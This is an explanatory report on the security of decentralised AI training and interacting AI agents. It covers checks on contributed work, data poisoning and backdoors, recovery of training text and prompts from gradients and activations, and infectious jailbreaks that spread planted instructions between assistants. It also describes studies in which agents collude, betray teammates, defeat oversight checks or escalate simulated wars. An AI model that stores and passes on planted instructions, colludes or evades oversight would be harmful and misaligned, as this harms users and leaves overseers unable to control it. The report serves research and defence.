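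Each participant's payment depended on the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, someone with ten processors would earn 10² = 100 units by combining them in one account, but only 10 × 1² = 10 by registering each one separately. This discourages people from joining under many names to earn more, although a saboteur may not care about the money.

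Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behaviour and that a harmful update may enter the model before the participant's rating falls. The scaling used in Covenant-72B limits the damage only from unusually large updates.

### What stayed central in Covenant-72B

Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but a validator chose whose updates counted. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, several validators on the Bittensor blockchain could put up deposits and score participants, and the blockchain combined their scores to set payments. But the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of selected participants and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. A dishonest validator in that position could exclude honest participants or admit a saboteur. Lidin and colleagues think later versions could decentralise these tasks too.

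Cloudflare's commercial storage was another central component. Participants could exchange updates through it without connecting directly to one another, and its reliable timestamps made deadlines enforceable. But every update had to pass through it, so an outage or a decision by Cloudflare to close the accounts could have halted the run.

Control over payments has also caused a dispute. Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor later in 2026, according to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who also helped develop Gauntlet, of having far more control than the network's public image suggests and of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. If they are true, one person could cut off participants' pay even if the validator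 scored their work accurately.

Recording work on a blockchain doesn't solve the problem of checking it either. *SoK* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 47 decentralised AI projects, lists agreement on the blockchain as the only security guarantee for 11 of them. Such agreement shows that many computers hold the same record, but it can't show that a distant processor did the recorded work unless the project also has a way to check that work. Only five of the 47 projects used zero-knowledge proofs.

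| Method | Added cost | What a passed check shows | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | Two more full runs | Most providers got the same result | Two of the three providers |
| Refereed delegation (Verde) | One more full run, with both runs 58% to 126% slower for Llama models on A100s | The result is exactly what the program should produce | One provider and the referee |
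| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | About 1% for the provider, plus a fast pass for the validator | The right model processed the text | The validator |
| Zero-knowledge proof | At least 10,000 times the original computation | The result is what the program should produce | Nobody among the participants, if the proof system is sound |
| Trusted hardware | Less than 7% for typical requests | A genuine processor ran the stated program | The manufacturer and anyone with physical access |
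| Statistical scoring (Gauntlet) | Test passes for a few updates per round | The update lowered the loss on a sample of text | The validator |

### How large a deposit deters cheating

Random checks can discourage cheating if participants have something to lose. Many projects require a stake, a deposit that the participant forfeits if caught. Suppose a participant gains *g* by skipping a job, the chance of an audit is *p*, and an audit always detects the cheating. The participant then loses the stake *S* with probability *p* and keeps the gain with probability 1 − *p*. Cheating fails to pay on average when

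pS > (1 − p)g.

If cheating gains a participant $10 and the chance of an audit is 5%, the stake must exceed 0.95 × $10 / 0.05 = $190. If the organisers audit only 1% of jobs, it must exceed $990, and if they audit 20%, just over $40 is enough. Expelling cheats, as INTELLECT-2 did, allows a smaller stake because they also lose future earnings.

Audits that make mistakes change the result. If an audit detects cheating only half the time, the real chance of being caught is 2.5%, and the stake must exceed $390. False alarms punish honest participants. With a stake of $190, a 5% audit rate and one false alarm in every 100 audits, an honest participant would lose an average of

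0.05 × 0.01 × $190 ≈ $0.10

per job. That may be acceptable if the job pays well, but a person who owns one graphics card might not want to risk $190 on a faulty test. Larger stakes deter more cheating but also keep out more of the people whom an open network is supposed to include.

This calculation works for people who want to save on computing costs, because the organisers know roughly how much they could save. A saboteur may gain much more from outside the system. If a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would gain $1 million from a backdoor in a widely used model, the same 5% audit rate would require a stake of about $19 million. No volunteer could pay that. The organisers also can't know what a saboteur stands to gain, and some attackers would accept any financial loss.

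Checking a random sample is a poor way to stop a single harmful contribution. If 5% of jobs are audited, a participant who cheats on 100 jobs has less than a 1% chance of escaping every audit, but a saboteur who needs only one bad contribution has a 95% chance of getting it through. Organisers who fear sabotage have to check every contribution before using it, with a method that can detect the harm.

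### Correct work can still do harm

None of these methods can show whether the training data or a participant's aims are harmless. All except Gauntlet compare the participant's work with a specified model or program. Verde, for example, can prove that a provider trained a model exactly as instructed on a particular set of documents. If 250 of those documents are poisoned, honest providers will all produce the same backdoored model, so no dispute will arise. Gauntlet tests the effect of an update, but only by measuring the loss on samples of text, which a backdoor barely changes.

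Checking the computation still rules out some attacks. Blagoev and colleagues, who poisoned shared reinforcement learning with malicious answers, suggest that an attacker who supplies a whole group of answers should make half of them poisoned but correct and the other half gibberish. The gibberish scores zero, which increases the advantage of the poisoned answers. INTELLECT-2's token check would probably reject the gibberish, because the model the attacker had promised to run would give it a very low probability. The attack that taught models a false sum depended on the attacker choosing suitable questions, and INTELLECT-2 would prevent this by assigning the problems.

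But an attacker can also do harm with answers that the promised model wrote. Blagoev and colleagues had the attacker generate 80 answers to each question and submit the longest of those that earned the highest reward, in order to teach other models to write needlessly long answers. The token check in their experiments accepted these answers because the right model had written them, and TOPLOC would accept them for the same reason.

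The stricter check that Blagoev and colleagues suggest, regenerating each answer from its random seed, could stop this if the organisers assign the seeds. The check requires different machines to produce identical results. RepOps can make them do so, but only for models that fit on a single processor, and it would slow participants down. Validators would also have to generate answers one token at a time instead of reading them in a single pass, so they would lose most of the speed advantage they had in INTELLECT-2.

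## What can participants learn or steal from a shared system?

To check an answer with TOPLOC, a validator has to read both the answer and the customer's request. Other shared systems expose information too, because participants have to exchange some of it to work together. A dishonest participant can reconstruct training data or users' prompts from what it receives, and in many systems it can keep a copy of the model.

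### Why an update reveals training data

Suppose a hospital trains a one-layer model that predicts a risk score from a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking status. If *x* is the patient's record, the prediction is w·x + b. With the usual squared loss, ½(prediction − true score)², the gradients are

gradient for w = error × x

gradient for b = error.

For a 62-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140 and a prediction error of 0.5, the hospital would send the gradients (31, 70, 0.5) and 0.5. Anyone who divides the first by the second recovers the patient's record, (62, 140, 1).

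Mixing records offers some protection. If the hospital averages in a 38-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 120 and an error of 0.25, the same division gives an age of 54, a blood pressure of 133 and a smoking value of two thirds. But a real layer has many outputs, and each one mixes the records in different proportions. An attacker can compare these mixtures to separate the records.

The same relationship holds in language models, as Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, explain. For a layer that multiplies its input X by weights W to produce Y, the gradient is

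∇_W = Xᵀ∇_Y.

X has one row of numbers for each token of text, and every column of the gradient is a mixture of those rows. If each row has 4,096 numbers and the text has 100 tokens, the mixtures fill at most 100 of the 4,096 available dimensions. An attacker can test which tokens in the vocabulary fit into that small space, and almost none will except those from the text. DAGER, an attack from 2024, relies on this test, which stops working when there are so many tokens that their mixtures fill nearly every dimension.

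### How much text attackers can recover

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from an update. The basic method, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) defines it, is to invent a batch of examples *B* and adjust it to minimise

distance(∇L(B), ∇L(B*)),

where B* is the real batch. The attacker needs the model's current weights, which participants in a data-parallel run already have.

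SOMP combines several of these ideas. It first selects tokens that fit the gradient, then uses a language model to assemble them into natural-sounding candidate sentences. It then calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced and looks for the small set of candidates whose gradients best add up to the real one. Li and Li tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap in individual words between the original and recovered text.

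| Reviews mixed into one gradient | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 |

With 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 on a stricter measure that also considers word order. The paper labels many of its stricter scores ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another, which makes the 76.4 less certain. Li and Li report that some meaningful text could be recovered even from 128 reviews.

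Training for longer before sending an update did little to protect the data. In a test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the participant went through its data 10 times before sending its combined change, and SOMP still scored about 95. Sending only an adapter doesn't guarantee privacy either. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered text, including a message about exercising more and eating about 1,200 calories a day, from adapter gradients that combined several users' data.

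These batches are realistic for an organisation that fine-tunes a model on a few private documents, but not for training a large model from scratch. Dividing Covenant-72B's total tokens by its steps and participants gives more than 10 million tokens per update, compared with about 66,000 for 128 reviews of 512 tokens. The run's heavy compression should also have made inversion harder, since Li and Li warn that SOMP may discard the right tokens when gradients are compressed or noisy. The text came from a common pool, so there was little to steal. A hospital consortium has much more to lose, and its members may train on far smaller batches.

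Membership inference aims only to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. That can still be harmful, because a patient's presence in an HIV clinic's records reveals a diagnosis. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest methods on models with up to 1 billion parameters. In practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, meaning that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They attacked finished models, but a participant who also sees individual updates has more information and could, for example, check whether a suspected record's gradient could be part of an update.

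### Reading prompts from intermediate results

People who can't fit a large model on one machine can run it together as a pipeline, for example on the public system Petals. Customers can run the first layers themselves so that their prompts never leave their machines, but strangers still receive the activations.

Those activations are enough to identify the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that different texts produce different activations, and found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that recovery therefore has a single correct answer and that the only difficulty is computing it.

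The computation is manageable because the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker with a copy of the earlier layers can try every possible first token, keep the one whose activations match, and then do the same for the second token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes at most 3.2 million trials instead of 32,000¹⁰⁰.

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a faster version that tries only about 20 likely candidates for each token. The researchers split Llama-65B among four participants and made the last one malicious, so it had to work back through 60 layers. It recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews in their correct positions, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. It also recovered 66% of names and other key terms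 without any error. When the second participant was the attacker instead, with only 20 layers to reverse, it recovered 92% of the tokens.

The attack works best on public models because their weights are available to everyone. But it also recovered 85.4% of tokens when the customer had fine-tuned the model with an adapter and the attacker knew only its own part of that adapter.

Qu and colleagues found no good defence. When each participant added a little noise to its activations, the attacker still recovered 87.7% of tokens. Ten times as much noise lowered this to 79.5% but made the model's answers much worse. Rounding the activations to 4 bits hindered the attack but also ruined the answers. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) instead trains the system to send activations that contain as little information about the prompt as possible while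 remaining useful for the task. It reports reducing attackers' success by up to 35% compared with existing defences. Against an attack that otherwise recovers nearly 90% of tokens, this could still leave much of a prompt readable.

### Keeping the model out of participants' hands

Data parallelism gives every participant a full copy of the model, so they don't need to steal it. This doesn't matter if the organisers intend to publish the weights, but it is a problem if they want to pay participants from the model's future earnings, because anyone with a copy could sell access to it or use it for free.

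Under pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only one stage, made up of a few layers, but an attacker can leave, rejoin under another name and collect a different stage each time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* presents a way to make stages collected at different times incompatible. For example, if two neighbouring stages multiply their input by 6 and then by 5, the result is 30 times the input. The first stage's weight is then multiplied by a random number, say 2, and the second stage's weight is divided by the same number. The weights are now 12 and 2.5, and the result is still 30 times the input. If the same is later done with 4, the weights become 48 and 0.625. An attacker who took the 6 at the start and the 0.625 at the end gets 3.75 times the input instead of 30.

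Real stages use a random table of numbers, or matrix, instead of the single number. For a model with 2,048 numbers per token, this matrix has about 4 million entries. Both stages discard it after use.

A participant still learns the latest matrix, so it can convert weights between neighbouring time steps. To assemble a language model, attackers therefore need every stage within three consecutive steps. If they control a share *p* of the machines, and there are *S* stages with *R* copies of each, their chance of success over *T* steps is

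1 − (1 − q^S)^(T − 2), where q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R).

Suppose the system fills 16 stages, with eight copies of each, from a pool of thousands of machines. If the weights didn't change, attackers with 1% of the machines would almost certainly collect every stage within 100 steps. Changing the weights lowers the attackers' chance to about 0.002% over a million steps, which is nearly a year if the weights change every 30 seconds. But attackers with 5% of the machines would have a 0.4% chance in any three steps and would almost certainly succeed within a day.

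An honest majority is therefore not enough. The formula assumes that the system randomly reassigns machines at every step. Pluralis proposes instead to keep each machine in its stage and make newcomers wait, which would slow attackers down. The result still depends on how much of the pool one group can control, and a group can hide its share by registering under many names.

Attackers with a full set of mismatched pieces could also try to repair the model by training it. In tests on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train from scratch. Attackers can calculate the missing matrix more directly if they see the activations for the same text at two different times. Pluralis considers this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but its experiments ran on a single machine, not on a live network with real attackers.

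The protection adds little overhead, about 3% to response times and 10% to memory use when people run the model, and 1.6% to training time. It doesn't stop customers from training an imitation on the model's answers. Pluralis acknowledges that it also has a drawback for safety, because nobody can inspect or disable weights that they can't assemble.

### Adding up updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of all updates without seeing any single one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem want to add 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If Ana and Ben choose 40, Ana and Cem 13, and Ben and Cem 25, they send

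Ana: 5 + 40 + 13 = 58

Ben: 7 − 40 + 25 = −8

Cem: 9 − 13 − 25 = −29.

The server adds these up and gets 21, the correct total, because the random numbers cancel. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a practical version in 2017 that still works when some participants drop out partway. For the 16-bit values they tested, it less than doubled the amount of data each participant sent.

Masking would add much more bandwidth in a run like Covenant-72B. Each participant saved bandwidth by sending a different small selection of entries, but the random numbers cancel only if everyone sends the same entries. Sending all 72 billion entries in masked form at 8 bits each would take 72 gigabytes per update, compared with about 2 gigabytes in the actual run. Participants could agree on a common selection in advance, but they would then leave out some of their largest changes.

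Secure aggregation also protects participants' data only as well as the sum of their updates hides it. If four participants each train on one review, the server receives the same mixture as when one participant trains on all four, and SOMP scored 94.4 on mixtures of that size.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results *A*,

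P(M(D) in A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in A) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. With ε = 0.1, adding someone's record can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. This limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was used can become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) confident that it was. That is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8. A project's claim of differential privacy therefore guarantees very little unless the project states its ε.

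The usual method is to shrink any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then add random noise in proportion to that length. This makes the model less accurate, and the loss is likely to be greatest for unusual records, because few others reinforce them. A server can add the noise once to the total, but then it has to see the raw updates. If 20 participants instead each add enough noise to hide their own update, the average ends up with about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as much noise as if the server had added it. Secure aggregation avoids this extra noise because nobody sees the updates separately, so each participant can add just a small share.

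*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well noise alone stops gradient inversion, using Google's Gemma-3-4B and passages of 16 tokens. DAGER recovered nothing once any noise was added, but the paper's own attack was more resistant to noise. With one passage, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 98.8 without noise to 71.1 with the strongest noise tested. With eight passages, it fell from 92.2 to 19.4, and matches on common words might explain part of that last score.

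The researchers present this as an attack on training defended by differential privacy, but they didn't limit the size of the gradients or calculate ε. They also used less noise than they could have, since in their own test the model's accuracy hardly changed until the noise was more than ten times as strong as the strongest level they attacked. Their results show that a token amount of noise is a poor defence, but not how well the attack would work against a run with a small, stated ε.

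### Encryption and sealed hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers without being able to read them. In principle this would protect both prompts and updates, but Qu and colleagues consider it far too slow for large language models.

Of these defences, only trusted hardware could hide prompts from the machines that process them at a price most users would accept. But it is still vulnerable to physical attacks such as TEE.fail, and the machine's owner may want to read the prompts.

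### Why privacy makes poisoning harder to catch

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that defences against sabotage need. If nine participants send +1 and a saboteur sends −100, the server receives only the total, −91, which shows that something is wrong but not who is responsible. If the saboteur sends −3 instead, the total is 6, which might look normal. Without the individual updates, the server can't take their median, Krum can't compare them, and Gauntlet can't test them one at a time.

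Differential privacy is easier to combine with these defences, and its limit on the size of gradients helps to reduce the damage a saboteur can do while complying with it. But the added noise makes hostile updates harder to detect. If honest updates vary three times as much, a hostile update can be about three times as far from the average without standing out.

Keeping weights secret creates a similar problem. SENTINEL, also from Pluralis, relies on a running average of past activations. If the stages keep changing their weights to prevent theft, old activations no longer match new ones. The verifiers would need the secret matrices to update their averages, and a dishonest verifier could then use the matrices to help reassemble the model.

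Covenant-72B could avoid this conflict because its participants trained on a common pool of text and could let a validator inspect their updates. A small group of hospitals can hide its updates and vet its members instead, though a hacked member would be hard to find. The conflict is worst for an open network that trains on private data. Wang and colleagues say it remains difficult for untrusted parties to work together reliably while protecting privacy.

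One compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups, so that the server sees each group's average and can take the median of those averages. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) suggests combining its robust aggregation methods with privacy protection in this way. The table shows what happens with 20 participants if every saboteur is in a different group.

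| Participants per group | Averages the server sees | Saboteurs the median tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no secrecy) | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 (full secrecy) | 1 | 0 |

Groups small enough to resist several saboteurs offer little privacy when each participant trains on only a few examples. In a group of two, a saboteur who colludes with the server can subtract its own update from the combined update and recover the other participant's update exactly.

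Participants can also prove something about an update without revealing it. In *RoFL* (2023), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues had participants attach a zero-knowledge proof that their hidden update was below a size limit. This stops the participant who sends −100, but not saboteurs who make small changes in the same direction. Proofs about billions of weights would also take a lot of computation.

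*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), by So, Güler and Avestimehr, lets the server learn the distance between each pair of updates but not the updates themselves. The method uses Krum, which needs only those distances, so it also has Krum's weaknesses.

Trusted hardware could support the widest range of checks. Participants would encrypt their updates so that only a sealed program could open them. The program would test each update and release only the combined result. Keeping the machine in a guarded data centre would make an attack like TEE.fail much harder, but every participant would then depend on the company that runs the data centre and on the manufacturer of the machine's processors.

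## What goes wrong when AI agents with different owners interact?

A network of agents can go wrong even when every agent does what its owner intended, whereas a shared training run goes wrong when a participant cheats or makes a mistake. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with two driving models based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American practice, and the other to the left, following Indian practice. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

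Testing either model among drivers with the same habits would probably have revealed no problem. The researchers created the clash on purpose. Agents that can talk to each other first could often avoid one, though drivers meeting an ambulance may not have time to talk.

Small errors can also add up along a chain of agents. Schroeder de Witt describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions about the articles at first, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite removed the same share of the remaining correct answers, that share was about 6%, which someone checking a single rewrite might accept.

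### Kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it, as the two driving models did. In conflict, agents have different goals and end up worse off than they needed to be, as in a war or an overfished lake. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete. Hammond and colleagues give the example of pricing software at German petrol stations.

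They conclude that it isn't enough to align each agent, meaning to make it do what its owner wants. If two owners have opposing interests, perfectly obedient agents will continue their conflict, possibly faster than the owners could.

Seven conditions make these failures more likely:

- information asymmetries: a trading agent can profit by misleading others about the state of the market;
- network effects: errors build up as agents rewrite one another's text;
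- selection pressures: cooperation can fail to develop over successive generations of agents;
- destabilising dynamics: trading programs react to one another's sales and prices collapse;
- problems of commitment and trust: an automatic system for retaliation may be unable to back down after a false alarm;
- emergent agency: several pricing programs together can keep prices high when none could do so alone;
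- weak multi-agent security: hostile instructions pass from one agent to the next.

Schroeder de Witt, who contributed to that report, focuses on attacks. His taxonomy from May 2025 has 11 classes and borrows several case studies from the report, so the two lists aren't independent evidence. In one class, agents may secretly collude while appearing to behave normally. In another, an attacker may divide a harmful task among several agents. The table gives an example of each of the other nine classes.

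| Threat | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy leaks and disinformation | In a travel-planning test, agents without safeguards leaked private data 70% of the time |
| Adversarial stealth | An agent carries an encrypted backdoor that inspection can't reveal |
| Exploitation | In a repeated game, an agent learned to steer its opponent's learning and earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents with limited access each collect a little information, and the pieces together reveal a secret |
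| Attacks on oversight | A model defeats a chain of safety checks run by other models |
| Emergent behaviour | In games with hidden roles, agents learned to betray teammates without any training in deception |
| Cascades | One compromised agent passes harmful instructions to others, which pass them on |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents playing the governments of eight countries started an arms race |
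| Threats to society | Fleets of agents send personalised scam messages and adjust them to the replies |

Some of these examples have stronger evidence than others. The leaks, betrayals and arms race happened in experiments, while the swarms and scams are mostly extrapolated from what simpler bots and human attackers already do. Cascades are among the threats researchers have tested most directly on current models.

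### How a jailbreak becomes infectious

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to ignore its rules. An infectious jailbreak also makes the agent pass the same input to other agents. It resembles a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but it can consist of ordinary text and doesn't need a flaw in the software. For the attack to spread through an agent, that agent has to read the input, keep it in its memory or files, and later reproduce it where another agent will find it.

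Its growth depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises in turn. If an agent reaches *k* others and compromises each with probability *p*, the average is

R = k × p.

If each compromised agent contacts 10 others and compromises each with a probability of 0.15, R is 1.5. The tenth generation would then contain about 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 newly compromised agents, and the twentieth more than 3,000. A filter that blocks half of the attempts lowers the probability to 0.075 and R to 0.75. Each generation is then smaller than the last on average, and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including the first. Even a mediocre filter can therefore stop an attack if it brings R below 1.

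Luck also affects whether an attack spreads, because R is an average. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attack with an R of 1.5 still has about a 37% chance of dying out, usually within the first few generations, but the attacker can then try again.

### The first experiments

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an infectious jailbreak in *Agent Smith* and tested it on simulated agents that could read images. The agents chatted in random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers had altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and then say something harmful.

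In the largest simulation, almost all of one million agents had misbehaved after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's introduction suggests that the attack began with one agent, but according to its description of the experiment, the researchers gave the image to 1,024 agents to save computing time. By the paper's formula, starting with one agent would have taken at least 2 × ln 1,024 ≈ 14 more rounds.

Agents could also recover, because each album held only a limited number of images and old ones dropped out. Let β be the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. An agent asks the questions only half the time, so early in an outbreak it infects an average of β/2 others per round. The infection therefore dies out if

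β ≤ 2γ,

and otherwise levels off when a share 1 − 2γ/β of the agents carry the image. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that share is 75%. Raising γ to 0.4 would eliminate the infection. In one test by Gu and colleagues, cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the share of agents misbehaving in the sixteenth round from 78% to 54%. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) bases a defence on the same threshold, with agents diagnosing and cleaning up infections locally.

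Plain text instructions infected no agents in the *Agent Smith* experiments. Later in 2024, *Prompt Infection* showed that text instructions alone could spread between agents, and that self-copying instructions usually worked better than others. Tagging agents' messages, when combined with other defences, made the attack much less successful.

Another defence gives agents false memories. Schroeder de Witt describes a 2025 experiment by Peigné and colleagues in which seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and malicious instructions could lead them to cause an explosion. Without a defence, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs. Giving every agent a memory of having refused a malicious request raised this to 83.3%, and adding a memory of having warned the others raised it to 90.0%. The agents accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests with or without the false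 memories.

### Tests on agents in 2026

The early experiments used simple agents in artificial settings. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tested an attack on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people run on their own machines, with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The 2,250 trials took place on a private network and used five language models. A trial succeeded only if the assistant saved the planted instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on.

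The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Malicious add-ons, which OpenClaw users can get from a public marketplace, worked in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Some models were also more vulnerable to repeated attempts. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, 54% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78% succeeded within three attempts.

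Zhang and colleagues project how the attack would spread if each assistant dealt with five others. R, the average number of assistants that each compromised one would infect, would be between 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for the most resistant model and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the most compliant. A filter that halved the probability of infection would lower these values to 1.0, the threshold for spread, and 2.1. But the projection assumes all assistants are alike, and the success rates assume up to three conversations of eight turns each, which is a lot of contact with a stranger. The attack also became less effective when assistants passed it on in their own words. Running each assistant in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but the researchers found that almost nobody used the necessary settings.

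*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion, such as devotion to whales or a belief that AI should dominate humans. In one experiment, an infected agent joined a team of five others writing software. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Harmless ideas spread more easily, even to some of the models that rejected the harmful one. Few agents converted when the infected agent could contact only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest.

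A second experiment was more like an open network. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory except what they had saved in files. Some ideas survived ten meetings, but others changed as agents passed them on. A message about agents' dependence on American technology became a concern about the stability of the Linux system they were running on. The agents kept passing it on, although the original political point had disappeared.

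A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a "real but currently limited risk". Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but they published their code and transcripts so that others can check the comparison.

Separately owned assistants often have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested assistants that had private memories and could not message each other, but whose users exchanged documents. The researchers hid instructions in one document. An assistant that stored these instructions in memory could add them to documents it wrote later, with the help of an outside server that restored the original wording. The experiment ran 36 simulated workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 people, twice per model.

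| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Chance of adopting it after reading an infected document | Runs in which the attack passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

These results depended on tailoring the attack to each model. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and they warn that this doesn't prove it immune. All the assistants in a run also used the same model. A real office may mix several products, which could slow an attack tuned to only one of them. But mixing models isn't a complete defence. Gu and colleagues split their agents equally between two models, tuned the image to both, and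 infected almost all of the agents.

Simple precautions would have blocked much of the attack. A program that checked whether a remembered instruction came from the user caught every infected memory from the main attack, though it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Restricting the assistants to a list of approved websites would have cut them off from the attacker's server. OpenClaw, which the assistants used, applies neither precaution by default.

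### Where the spread model is too simple

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports larger simulations with 30 assistants and three infected documents. Assistants infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, so R was above 1. Infections rose steadily, by about one assistant every two time steps, rather than accelerating as the simple model predicts. Assistants had to wait until a user gave them an infected document, and the number of uninfected assistants soon shrank.

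The simple model also gives every agent the same number of contacts. In the larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. This can make a filter that looks sufficient on average fail. Suppose 10% of agents deal with 55 others each and the rest with only 5, so the average is still 10. Busy agents take part in more exchanges, so they make up 55% of the agents that an attack reaches. The typical agent it reaches therefore has

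0.55 × 55 + 0.45 × 5 = 32.5 contacts.

If we leave out the contact that passed the attack on, R is 31.5 × 0.075 ≈ 2.4 even with the filter, so the attack grows. If the organisers instead protected only the busy agents, and did so perfectly, an ordinary agent would have four other contacts, 45% of them unprotected. R would fall to 4 × 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.27 with no filter on the other agents. This calculation assumes agents choose their contacts at random, but it shows why it can make sense to screen the most widely shared documents first.

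Documents can also stay infectious after the agents have recovered. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory does little good if the assistant reads the same file again the next day. *p* also changes over time, because agents garble messages, owners install updates and attackers change their wording to get past a filter.

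### Races, market crashes and shared resources

Agents can also damage a network without hostile instructions. Schroeder de Witt describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. Each country's build-up gave the others a reason to respond. The results are a warning about using such models as military advisers, but a game is weak evidence of what governments would let them do.

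In financial markets, programs with different owners react to one another. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to this "flash crash" by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. These were conventional programs with fixed strategies, and Schroeder de Witt expects AI agents to be able to exploit such imbalances more flexibly.

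A feedback loop has a threshold, much as an infectious jailbreak does. Suppose every 1% fall in a price triggers automatic sales that lower it by another 0.8%. Those sales trigger more sales, and the initial 1% fall grows to about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5%. If each 1% fall triggered a further fall of 1% or more, the price would keep dropping until buyers stepped in or the exchange halted trading. A company that tested only the program it sells would never see this effect.

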